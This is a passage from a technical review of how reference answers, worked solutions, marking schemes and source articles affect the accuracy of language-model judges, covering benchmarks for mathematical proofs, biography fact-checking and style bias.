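This evidence is weaker than it looks because the expert edited only 23 references, which the researchers had picked from cases GPT-4o judged wrongly, so its score on them could hardly fall. However, the expert didn't see the two replies or the human preference, so the edits weren't tailored to the right verdict. GPT-4.1's gain is a little more convincing because the researchers didn't choose the cases from its mistakes, although the two models probably fail on many of the same pairs.

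### Style and self-preference

Those 319 difficult pairs come from LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the worse reply has an engaging tone, neat formatting or another feature that might fool a judge. If references keep a judge's attention on content, they should help a lot on these pairs. The 11 open-weight judges improved from 61.7% with the plain prompt to 74.9% with RefEval, the largest gain on any of the five datasets.

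But directions without a reference had already brought them to 67.8%, so the reference added 7.1 points. It added 7.3 points on HREF, a dataset of ordinary instructions without misleading pairs. References improved verdicts on misleading pairs, but these figures don't show that references counter stylistic bias in particular.

A judge might do better if it only had to decide whether a candidate's final answer agrees with the reference, since it would have less reason to be swayed by length or polish. That bias is large enough to be worth removing. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 judges without references on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The judges lost between 12.9 and 33.1 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

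Giving the judge a reference answer suits only questions with a definite answer. On open-ended requests, a judge that has to look for similarity to the reference may replace a bias toward elaborate replies with a bias toward the reference's style.

Judges may also favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, the five judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own than when they came from other models. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. Human-written references reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap.

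Self-preference, in the usual sense of favoring one's own writing style, is probably only part of the explanation. A model that mistakenly puts the cost of the telephone lease at $3,000 will give that answer as a candidate and accept it as a judge, even if it can't identify the author. A correct reference exposes the shared mistake, which would explain why the gap narrows. The gap doesn't close completely, so some self-preference may remain.

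This complicates the advice to use model-written references once a person has checked them. The judge's own unchecked answers increased the bias compared with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues warn that checked answers might too, and leave the question to later work. Until someone tests it, the cautious choice is to take the reference from a model that is neither the judge nor a candidate.

### Results with judges from late 2026

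Most of the judges described so far date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models can answer many of the questions those judges couldn't. Subramanian's November 2026 study uses 14 more recent judges, all of them decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict in one step and write no reasoning or critique. They are fast and cheap to run but can't work through a problem before judging it, so they should benefit from being given the answer.

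GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer for each prompt, and the judge decided whether a candidate's final answer agreed with it. The table shows accuracy for six of the judges on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is correct, and on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four.

| Judge | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, reference | RewardBench 2, no reference | RewardBench 2, reference |
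|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 74.6% | 91.1% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Clef-flash | 68.0% | 82.0% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% |

On JudgeBench, all 14 judges improved when given a correct reference answer, and 11 of them reached 90.3% to 93.4%. Those scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of GPT-5.6 (93.1%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7%), two much more expensive judges that reasoned before answering but had no reference.

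The format changed along with the reference, since the judges without references compared two answers side by side. This change can't explain the gains, because d1-ultra scored 84.3% and Kev-4B 68.3% when they assessed each answer separately against a checklist. The small judges improved because they had access to GPT-5.6's answers. Their scores probably can't rise much beyond the accuracy of those answers, which nobody had checked.

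On RewardBench 2, the reference lowered the scores of four of the strongest judges and raised those of the other ten. Many of the benchmark's prompts test qualities such as safety or instruction following, where there may be no final answer to match. Asking a strong judge only whether a response agrees with the reference probably discards information the judge would have used. The drop resembles GPT-4o's loss under RefMatch, though these judges are two years newer.

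The approach is most economical when many candidates answer the same question, because they can share one reference. In a test with 16 candidates per question, the 14 judges given a reference put a correct answer first in 87.2% to 92.8% of cases. GPT-5.6 with reasoning but no reference did so in 91.2%. One GPT-5.6 reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent per question, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

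Subramanian doesn't report how GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5 score when given a reference. A reference could improve Opus's verdicts on JudgeBench only slightly, because it already gets only 5.3% wrong. The GPT-4o results suggest testing such judges on questions they can't answer instead. Shah and colleagues' test with replaced internet standards comes closer to that, because Claude Opus 4.5 missed several outdated citations on its own but almost none when given a correct record of replacements.

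## What does a worked solution add to critiques of mathematics?

A reference answer can show that a mathematical solution is wrong, but the judge still has to find the mistake. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but 16 numbers are multiples of both, so the worked solution is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. A student forgets to subtract the overlap and answers 50 + 33 = 83.

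Without a reference, the judge has to find the overlap itself. The student's two counts and the addition are correct, so a judge that only rechecks each line will approve the solution. If the prompt includes only the correct answer, 67, the judge can calculate that the student's answer is 16 too high. It might trace the error to the 16 multiples of 6, or it might wrongly guess that the student miscounted the multiples of 3. With the full solution, it can identify the missing subtraction and explain that the student counted 6, 12, 18 and so on twice.

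Suppose two more students each write 100 − 33 = 67. One subtracts the 33 numbers that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, which is a valid method. The other subtracts the 33 multiples of 3, which is invalid and gives 67 only by coincidence. A judge with only the answer would pass both. A judge that matched their steps to the worked solution might fail both, because neither student has a 50 or a 16, and both subtract a 33 where the worked solution adds one. To grade them correctly, the judge has to check what each 33 stands for.

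### Training a judge with worked solutions

AI judges often approve wrong steps. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call it rubber-stamping when a judge accepts a flawed solution without understanding it and gives misleading feedback. They saw this in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and designed a training method called SCRIT to reduce it. The model first writes critiques with a worked solution in the prompt, then trains on the best of them with the solution removed.

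The researchers started with 452,000 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and had seven models solve them. They kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong final answer. After further filtering they had 665,000 candidate solutions, half right and half wrong. For each candidate, they picked another solution to the same problem at random, one with the right final answer, to serve as the reference. Qwen then wrote what they call a contrastive critique, in four stages:

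1. Analyse the reference for its key concepts, crucial steps and likely pitfalls.
2. Check the candidate one step at a time, stopping at the first error.
3. Conclude whether the candidate is correct and, if not, which step is the first wrong one.
4. Write a correction that follows the candidate's approach up to the error and then finishes properly.

For the student who answered 83, the first stage should show that the multiples of 6 must be subtracted. The second stage should stop at 50 + 33, and the correction should keep both counts and subtract 16 from their sum.

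A judge with a reference can also approve every step and then reject the final answer just because it differs from the reference. For example, it might accept 50 + 33 = 83 and then give the correct answer as 67. To remove such critiques, the researchers had Qwen check each correction without the reference, and kept the critique only if Qwen found no error in the correction. A correction that jumps from 83 to 67 should fail this check. But the check depends on the same unaided judgment that leads to rubber-stamping, so it probably let some bad critiques through.

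With a worked solution in the prompt, 51.4% of Qwen's critiques passed overall. The pass rate was 91.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 27.1% on olympiad problems.

The references weren't fully reliable either. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key, so a reference could have been the meaningless version of 100 − 33 = 67. A model generated the key, and when people checked a sample of 100 answers, they found about 85% were right.

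Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen on 170,000 of the critiques that had passed. Each training prompt contained only the problem and the candidate, and the judge is given no reference when it is in use. Any improvement must therefore come from training.

They tested it on their *RealCritic* benchmark. On deliberately wrong solutions, the share that Qwen corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, close to the 51.6% of OpenAI's o1-mini. These averages include three sets of science questions. On the five mathematics sets alone, the average rose from 38.7% to 47.5%. The gain was smaller, from 57.7% to 62.1%, when right and wrong solutions were mixed evenly.

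The researchers also measured whether the judge could locate the first error. It had to name a step within one of the step human annotators had marked and produce a valid correction. An F1 score that combines results on right and wrong solutions rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, still well below o1-mini's 58.9%.

Training on critiques might have helped however they were written, so the researchers compared three ways of writing them for the same problems and solutions. One, direct critique, uses no reference. In another, bug injection, the model inserts an error into a correct solution and then critiques the result.

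Direct critique raised the error-location score by less than one point, to 38.7%, while contrastive critique raised it by seven points. The correction rate, averaged over three kinds of test, was 53.0% before training, 55.1% after direct critique and 58.3% after contrastive critique. Bug injection lowered the correction rate to 49.0%, apparently because Qwen kept inserting the same simple errors, such as arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

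In a smaller run with 10,000 training examples, leaving out the check on corrections lowered the error-location score from 40.2% to 37.2%, slightly below the untrained model's score.

These comparisons are good evidence that worked solutions lead to better training critiques, but they don't show how much it helps a judge to have a worked solution in its prompt while grading.

### Right verdicts for false reasons

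In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to get more careful critiques without worked solutions. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step of a solution twice, the second time by using a different method or looking for flaws in the first critique. They kept a solution's critiques only if the second verdict on every step matched a human label, and trained a smaller model on the critiques they kept.

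Their main example asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even numbers. If the first number is x and the sum is y², then 4x + 12 = y². The candidate solution states, without a proper explanation, that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critique from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeats and approves this claim. The trained model's critique works through the algebra at length and rejects the claim on the grounds that y only has to be even.

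The researchers present the trained model's critique as the better one, but the claim it disputes is true. Because x is even, y can only be 6, 10, 14 and so on, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. (If y were 8, x would be 13, which is odd.) It would have been fair to criticize the step for lacking a justification. The trained model failed to account for x being even, and a worked solution might have prevented that mistake.

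Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem in *RefCritic*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. This raised its accuracy in judging solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the trained model often reached the right verdict through flawed or shallow reasoning, and its feedback was vague. A model that used these critiques to revise its solutions solved 15.0% of the problems, barely more than the 14.4% before revision.

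### Grading proofs with and without a reference

Some competition problems have a final answer to check, but many ask only for a proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build judges for both kinds of olympiad problem. The final-answer judge was given a reference answer and agreed with human graders on 98.9% of answers. The proof judge was given a worked solution and grading guidelines, but the researchers still relied on human experts for their main results.

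In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested how much each kind of reference helps models grade proofs. They collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and human experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six models graded the proofs with no reference, with a worked solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. A marking scheme lists the points that each part of a proof earns and the deductions for typical mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and their worked solutions.

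The table shows the average gap, in points, between each judge's scores and the experts' scores. Lower is better.

| Judge | No reference | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
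| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A worked solution helped every judge, but a marking scheme helped more. Adding the worked solution to the scheme raised the judge's scores in all six cases, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This reduced the error only for o3, which had been too strict with the scheme alone. Most of the other judges were already too generous.

Much of the benefit came from catching bad proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 with no reference gave 1.7 points too many on average. It gave full marks to one proof of a problem from the Putnam, an American university competition. With the worked solution and marking scheme, it identified that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Without a reference, o3 also clearly overscored proofs for problems it couldn't solve itself, which fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that references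 help most on such questions.

The marking scheme's advantage is partly an artefact, because the human experts had used the same schemes. Ma and colleagues checked this by giving o3 the worked solution with a different scheme. o3's error was 1.33 points with the worked solution alone and 0.96 when it also had the experts' scheme. It was 1.16 with a new scheme from the model and prompt that had produced the experts' scheme, and 1.20 with a scheme that o3 wrote. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing up the points as the experts did.

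In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that doesn't depend on the judge sharing the experts' marking scheme. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its own scheme from a worked solution before grading. They tested it on 90 solutions to problems considered for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and on a larger set from the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart, the USAMO.

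On the larger set, the average error was 2.32 points with no reference and 2.27 with a worked solution. When the judge turned the worked solution into a marking scheme before grading, the error fell to 1.49, and the best version of the scheme reduced it to 1.26. On the 90 solutions, the errors were 1.76, 1.58, 1.26 and 1.19, in the same order. Averaging several runs of the judge without a reference didn't consistently reduce the error, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains.

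Without a reference, the judge could already tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but its main difficulty was deciding how many points an incomplete proof deserved. A worked solution shows a full route to the result without assigning points to each part. If the judge writes a grading scheme first, it has to assign those points before it reads the candidate proof. The form of the scheme can also matter. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), a more concise scheme improved grading.

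More recent results are less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 candidates by putting errors into worked solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. Fourteen models graded them without a reference, and again with both the original solution and the marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with human grades using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

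The solution and scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average. The best score without them was 0.53, and no judge reached 0.70 with them. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the solution and scheme. Ospanov and colleagues examined the outputs and found that these models often couldn't follow the worked solution and made things up.

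The small gain is surprising because the test should have favoured judges with a reference. Each candidate was an altered copy of the worked solution, so a careful comparison should reveal the changes. The researchers had also chosen the errors to match deductions in the marking scheme. Still, 48 candidates from six problems is a small sample, and the test can't show how the judges treat proofs that use a different method from the worked solution.

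Judges can still be too generous when they have a marking scheme. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026), seven models graded more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems using marking schemes that human experts had refined. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. All the judges had marking schemes, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without them.

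### Valid proofs that differ from the reference

Human graders are supposed to accept any sound argument. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to a complete proof even if it used a different method from the reference. A judge that treats the reference as the only correct solution will mark such proofs down.

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) saw this happen in a university computer science course. OpenAI's o3-mini graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, with the instructor's solution and marking criteria in the prompt. It sometimes lowered a student's mark because their approach differed a lot from the instructor's. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

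When marking the quality of solutions, o3-mini chose the same mark as graduate teaching assistants in 67% of cases, while undergraduate and graduate assistants agreed in 87%. Agreement between o3-mini and the graduate assistants fell to 33% on the last part of the question. The study had no test without the instructor's solution, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from comparing answers with that solution.

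The obvious remedy is to tell the judge that other methods are allowed. The main prompt in Ma and colleagues' study described the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". If a proof used another valid method, the judge was to identify the parts equivalent to items in the scheme and award the same points. A stricter prompt told the judge to follow the scheme literally and penalise departures from it.

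The flexible prompt worked better for o3, with an average error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 under the strict one. The strict prompt worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average error of 1.23 points compared with 1.34, and also for o4-mini. Both of these judges were too generous under the flexible prompt, and the strict prompt lowered the scores they gave overall. It also made all three judges worse at ranking different proofs of the same problem, possibly because it penalised valid alternatives. The averages mix ordinary and unusual proofs, so they don't show whether strict grading treats unusual proofs fairly.

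A flexible prompt also can't fully make up for a scheme that follows a single solution. Experts who reviewed the schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official proof. For one olympiad problem, the model-written scheme gave points for each of those steps, while the official scheme gave points based on how strong a bound the student had proved. A student who proved a useful but weaker bound by another method could earn points under the official scheme but none under the model's.

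Mahdavi and colleagues reduced this difficulty by collecting many worked solutions to each problem from an online forum. The judge groups them by similarity and uses the group closest to the candidate solution as the reference. The scheme that performed best on their larger set also awards points for milestones (intermediate results) that the candidate solution proves in the same or an equivalent form, whatever steps it takes.

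Both methods need a reference that has something in common with the candidate. Suppose a student validly subtracts the 33 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 from 100 to get 67. This solution shares no intermediate result with the reference 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, where 33 counts the multiples of 3, so milestones from that reference would give the student no credit before the final answer. If the collection included a solution that used the student's method, the judge could compare the two directly. Otherwise the judge has to check for itself that there are 33 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 and that subtracting them from 100 leaves the ones the question asks for.

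## How does a judge check a biography against an encyclopedia article?

Researchers usually have the judge check each claim in a biography against a source article, most often the person's Wikipedia entry. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, but a biography makes dozens of separate claims, and a few can be false while the rest are true. A single verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't show how many of the claims are true.

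### Why researchers test on biographies

The approach became standard with *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They chose biographies because most of their claims are specific and objective, such as where someone grew up or which prize they won. One Wikipedia article usually covers the main facts of a person's life without contradicting itself, though it leaves out others.

Biographies also let researchers vary the difficulty without changing the question. Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the most famous people in the test, but only 16% of its claims about the most obscure. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) used biographies for much the same reasons, drawing 8,541 people from real Google queries.

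### The FActScore procedure

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. The systems were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Their biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims each. The automatic version of FActScore checks a biography in four steps:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The paper calls these atomic facts.
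2. A retrieval model picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia article.
3. A judge receives the passages and one claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

A system's FActScore is the average over its biographies, leaving out any that it declined to write.

Splitting sentences into claims is necessary because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But the splitting also affects the score, since every claim counts equally. When people revised InstructGPT's lists of claims, they split some claims further in 18% of cases and merged some in 34%.

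To find out how well the automatic version works, Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers about $4 per biography to label the claims. By these labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The fact-checkers could mark a claim as irrelevant, but it still counted in the total. This lowered PerplexityAI's score because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, it would have scored about 85%.

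The paper reports that the automatic score comes within 2 percentage points of the human one, but this is true only with the best judge for each system. The judge that combined a small LLaMA model with a second check based on word probabilities was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT as the judge was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points on the same three systems.

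These figures also measure the accuracy of the overall score, not of the individual verdicts. Suppose an article supports 60 of 100 claims, and a judge wrongly passes ten and wrongly fails ten others. Its estimate is 60%, which is correct, even though it misjudged a fifth of the claims. In the test, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the LLaMA judge did, but most of its mistakes were false acceptances, so they pushed the score up instead of cancelling out. Cancelling errors do little harm when the scores are used to rank systems, but someone who wants to correct a biography needs to know which claims are wrong.

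Min and colleagues examined 30 of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge and found that most began with retrieval. In 70% of them, the five retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model. Only one of the 30 was a plain misjudgment made with the right passage in the prompt.

### Supported, contradicted and absent claims

FActScore sorts claims into supported and not supported. The second group includes both claims the article contradicts and claims it doesn't mention.

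Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Ines Corvo was an engineer from Porto. She designed the Almar footbridge, which opened in 1972, and she played the cello." Her encyclopedia article confirms that she was an engineer from Porto and designed the footbridge, but it gives the opening year as 1968 and has nothing about music.

| Claim | Article |
|---|---|
| Corvo was an engineer | Supported |
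| Corvo came from Porto | Supported |
| Corvo designed the Almar footbridge | Supported |
| The footbridge opened in 1972 | Contradicted |
| Corvo played the cello | Absent |

If claims absent from the article count as unsupported, as they do in FActScore, the biography scores 3/5, or 60%. If the scorer leaves those claims out, the biography scores 3/4, or 75%. If Corvo did play the cello, four of the five claims are true, so the biography's actual accuracy is 80%, higher than either score.

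How a judge counts claims missing from the source matters much more when there are many of them. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people check 320 claims from several kinds of model-written text against Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. Counting the undecided claims as unsupported gives a score of 55%, while excluding them gives 95%.

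Contradictions were more common in FActScore's biographies. Of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true, such as an actress's role in a well-known film. Min and colleagues call these "page-level contradictions", but the annotators were suspicious of the claims only because the article omitted them. Doubting a claim for that reason is reasonable when it concerns a major film role, but not when it concerns a hobby.

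A useful critique would distinguish the two failures. The judge can quote the article's date for the footbridge and ask for a correction. It can only note that the article doesn't support the cello claim, and the writer may have to find support elsewhere or cut it.

### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

SAFE, a method from 2024, kept FActScore's way of splitting a text but replaced the Wikipedia article with Google Search. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE also added two steps between splitting and checking. One rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, for example by replacing "his" with a name. The other drops claims that aren't worth checking.

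SAFE also changed the score. A model can get 100% on FActScore by writing "Corvo was an engineer" and stopping there. SAFE's score, which VeriScore adopted, rewards coverage as well. Like MetaCritique's score for critiques, it is an F1 that combines precision (P) and recall (R), which are defined here as:

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

S is the number of supported claims, C is the number of all claims, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models make in answers of the same kind. If K is 5, the one-line biography has a P of 1 and an R of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The five-claim biography, with three supported claims, has an F1 of 0.6. Coverage only counts supported claims, so a biography can get full marks while leaving out the most important thing the person did.

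VeriScore's main change was to extract only verifiable claims, those describing an event or state that outside sources could confirm. FActScore and SAFE split all text into claims, including opinions and jokes. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and four overlapping claims about a museum from another, including that it "is a place", so a single sentence counted four times. VeriScore's extractor is also given the neighbouring sentences, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step.

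Three people compared the two methods' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The comparison favoured VeriScore, however. The raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers had also run SAFE without the step that drops claims not worth checking. (They report that this step sometimes removes verifiable claims too.)

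These changes matter less for biographies than for advice or explanations, where a larger share of the text can't be verified. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of factuality in long answers, used VeriScore with GPT-5 as the model.

Searching the web can confirm true claims that Wikipedia leaves out, such as Corvo's cello playing, but the reference is then no longer one fixed document. VeriScore gives its judge the titles and short extracts of up to ten search results, and these results can change from one month to the next.

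### Rating the whole biography at once

Checking 40 claims one at a time takes 40 calls to the judge. A cheaper method is to put the whole article and the whole biography in one prompt and ask for a rating. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with DeepSeek-V3. The judge's instructions are to find every factual claim, check whether the Wikipedia text supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and then rate the biography's accuracy from 1 to 5.

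The judge reads the full article instead of five passages, which avoids the most common cause of error in FActScore. The judge can also weigh errors by their importance. FActScore counts a wrong profession and a wrong opening year equally, while a judge's rating can treat the wrong profession as worse.

But the rating is hard to interpret. On the scale that Xiao and colleagues used, a 4 means the article supports most claims and any errors are minor, and a 3 means it supports "a moderate number". The Corvo biography could reasonably get either. The prompt also asks the judge to output only the rating, so a reader can't tell which claim lowered it, or even whether the judge checked every claim. Asking for the claims and their labels along with the rating would fix this and still take only one call.

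There is also less evidence that such ratings are accurate. Xiao and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 summaries of government reports, and the two agreed on factual consistency in 86% of cases, but they did not make this comparison for biographies. Summaries are easier to judge because the system under test was given the report and was supposed to use nothing else. The models wrote the biographies from what they had learned in training, so the biographies can contain true claims that the Wikipedia article omits.

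### Restricting the judge to the article

How a judge treats such claims depends on its instructions. Xiao and colleagues' prompt defines accuracy as agreement with the Wikipedia text. In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one claimed achievement of a computer scientist, along with information about that person from Wikipedia. They asked for a one-word answer on whether the claim was correct "based on the above reference and your own knowledge".

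If the judge may use only the article, it has to fail the cello claim or label it absent, even if it learned in training that Corvo played. Anyone with the article can check the verdict, because it covers only whether this article supports the claim. However, the judge raises a false alarm whenever a true claim is missing from the article.

If the judge may also use its own knowledge, it can pass the cello claim. It can also accept 1972 as the opening year if it learned that date, which may correct an error in the article or introduce one from the model's training. But a one-word answer doesn't show whether the judge relied on the article or on its training. A plausible invention about an obscure person may pass because nothing in the article rules it out. Scores are also harder to compare across studies, because two judges with the same article may have learned different things about the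 person.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the need for outside knowledge by asking for only five achievements per scientist. They explain that longer texts might go beyond what the Wikipedia reference covers.

Telling a judge to use only the article doesn't guarantee that it will. One of the judges in the FActScore study accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though its prompt included passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues blame an association between the name and the nationality that the model had learned in training. The question "True or False?" may have made the error more likely, since it is about truth and not about what the passages support.

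### Judging with and without the article

Several studies show how well judges assess biographies using only what they learned in training. *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) appears to be one of them, but it is less informative than it looks. It used WikiBio, a set of 238 model-written biographical passages in which people had labelled each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. GPT-4o's scores for the passages had a correlation of 0.40 with the human labels. The correlation was 0.27 for GPT-4o mini and close to zero for two Llama models.

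Besta and colleagues blame the judges' own hallucinations, which would make sense if the judges had no article. But they don't state in the main text whether the judges had one, and they don't compare judges with and without an article, so the result can't show how much an article helps.

The best methods in that test reached 0.74 without any article. They had the model write several answers to the same request and measured how well the answers agreed, on the assumption that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it makes up. CheckEmbed does this by turning each whole answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists.

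The FActScore study compares judging with and without the article. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the same claims, once with only the claim in the prompt and once with the five Wikipedia passages added. The table shows the share of claims ChatGPT passed and an F1 score, out of 100, for how well it identified unsupported claims.

| Biographies by | Supported, by human labels | Passed without article | Passed with passages | F1 without article | F1 with passages |
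|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% | 40.0 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% | 25.4 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% | 25.4 | 65.8 |

Without the article, ChatGPT passed nearly twice as many of InstructGPT's claims as it should have. It also ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate system, last. It estimated that 74.8% of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, close to the true 71.5%, but it was mostly wrong about which claims were unsupported, with an F1 of 25.4. A judge that rejected every claim would have had a higher F1 for all three systems.

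The passages also improved the performance of two LLaMA judges on biographies from all three systems. The smaller judge's F1 on InstructGPT's biographies rose from 61.2 to 78.7. Checking claims against other answers from the same system gave 66.0. The best results on WikiBio came from this idea, and Min and colleagues suspect that it works better there because the people in WikiBio are more famous.

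These judges date from 2023, and newer ones have probably learned much more about well-known people. The gap is likely to last longest for obscure people, as with the questions that Krumdick and colleagues' judges couldn't answer. Liu and Wu's results also suggest that models judge biographies poorly without an article. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each estimate, without one, the probability that each claim in biographies it had written was true. Llama's estimates were off by about 34 percentage points and Mistral's by about 25, based on the square roots of the published squared errors.

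Liu and Wu then applied a standard statistical correction to the estimates. This cut Llama's error to about 2 points overall, but the error was still about 25 points in the worst of 77 subgroups. They examined a different confidence measure in detail and found the largest errors in subgroups of people with few entries in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. A judge without an article can therefore look well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about little-known people.

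High scores from judges without references deserve some suspicion. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 passed only 26.6% of Llama 3's claims about computer scientists when it had the Wikipedia information. It passed 90.0% of Llama 3's claims in long descriptions of various objects, for which it had no reference. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, since naming a scientist's major achievements may be harder than describing an object. But ChatGPT's leniency in the FActScore test suggests that the missing reference could explain part of the gap.

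### Two people with one name

Even with the right articles, a judge that checks claims one at a time can miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a Llama 2 biography of Dick Hanley, which describes him as a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man from American football who died in 1970. Each claim has support in Wikipedia, so the biography scores 100% even though it merges the two men into one.

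The same thing could happen with Ines Corvo's biography. Suppose the cellist was a different woman with the same name and her own article. A judge that can draw on both articles will pass the cello claim, and the engineer's biography will score 4/5 instead of 3/5. A judge using its own knowledge could make the same mistake if it learned about the cellist in training.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists as belonging to more than one person, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave five language models passages about each name and asked for a biography. Four open models often merged different people into one. For instance, a biography of the historian John Hemming gave him the school of another John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

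Their remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that article alone. The Hemming biography's score falls from 100% to 71%. A biography that clearly describes two different men called Joseph F. Smith keeps its score of 87%, because each group has its own article. When people applied both measures to biographies by two of the open models, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore.

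FActScore's automatic version is partly protected because it retrieves passages only from the article of the person the researchers had in mind. The danger is greater when the judge can search all of Wikipedia or the web. VeriScore, for example, uses each claim as a separate search query. A search for "Dick Hanley died in 1970" would probably return pages about the Dick Hanley known for football, and the judge couldn't tell from that claim alone that the rest of the biography is about a swimmer.

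## Should the judge see the source, a reference answer or both?

In the earlier example about the cost of adding a second floor, the judge detected the assistant's error only when it was given the retrieved passages. The example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of replies in which human annotators marked the errors. A reference answer such as "$100 to $300 per square foot" would have exposed the same error with much less reading, so a developer might reasonably give the judge the passages, the answer or both.

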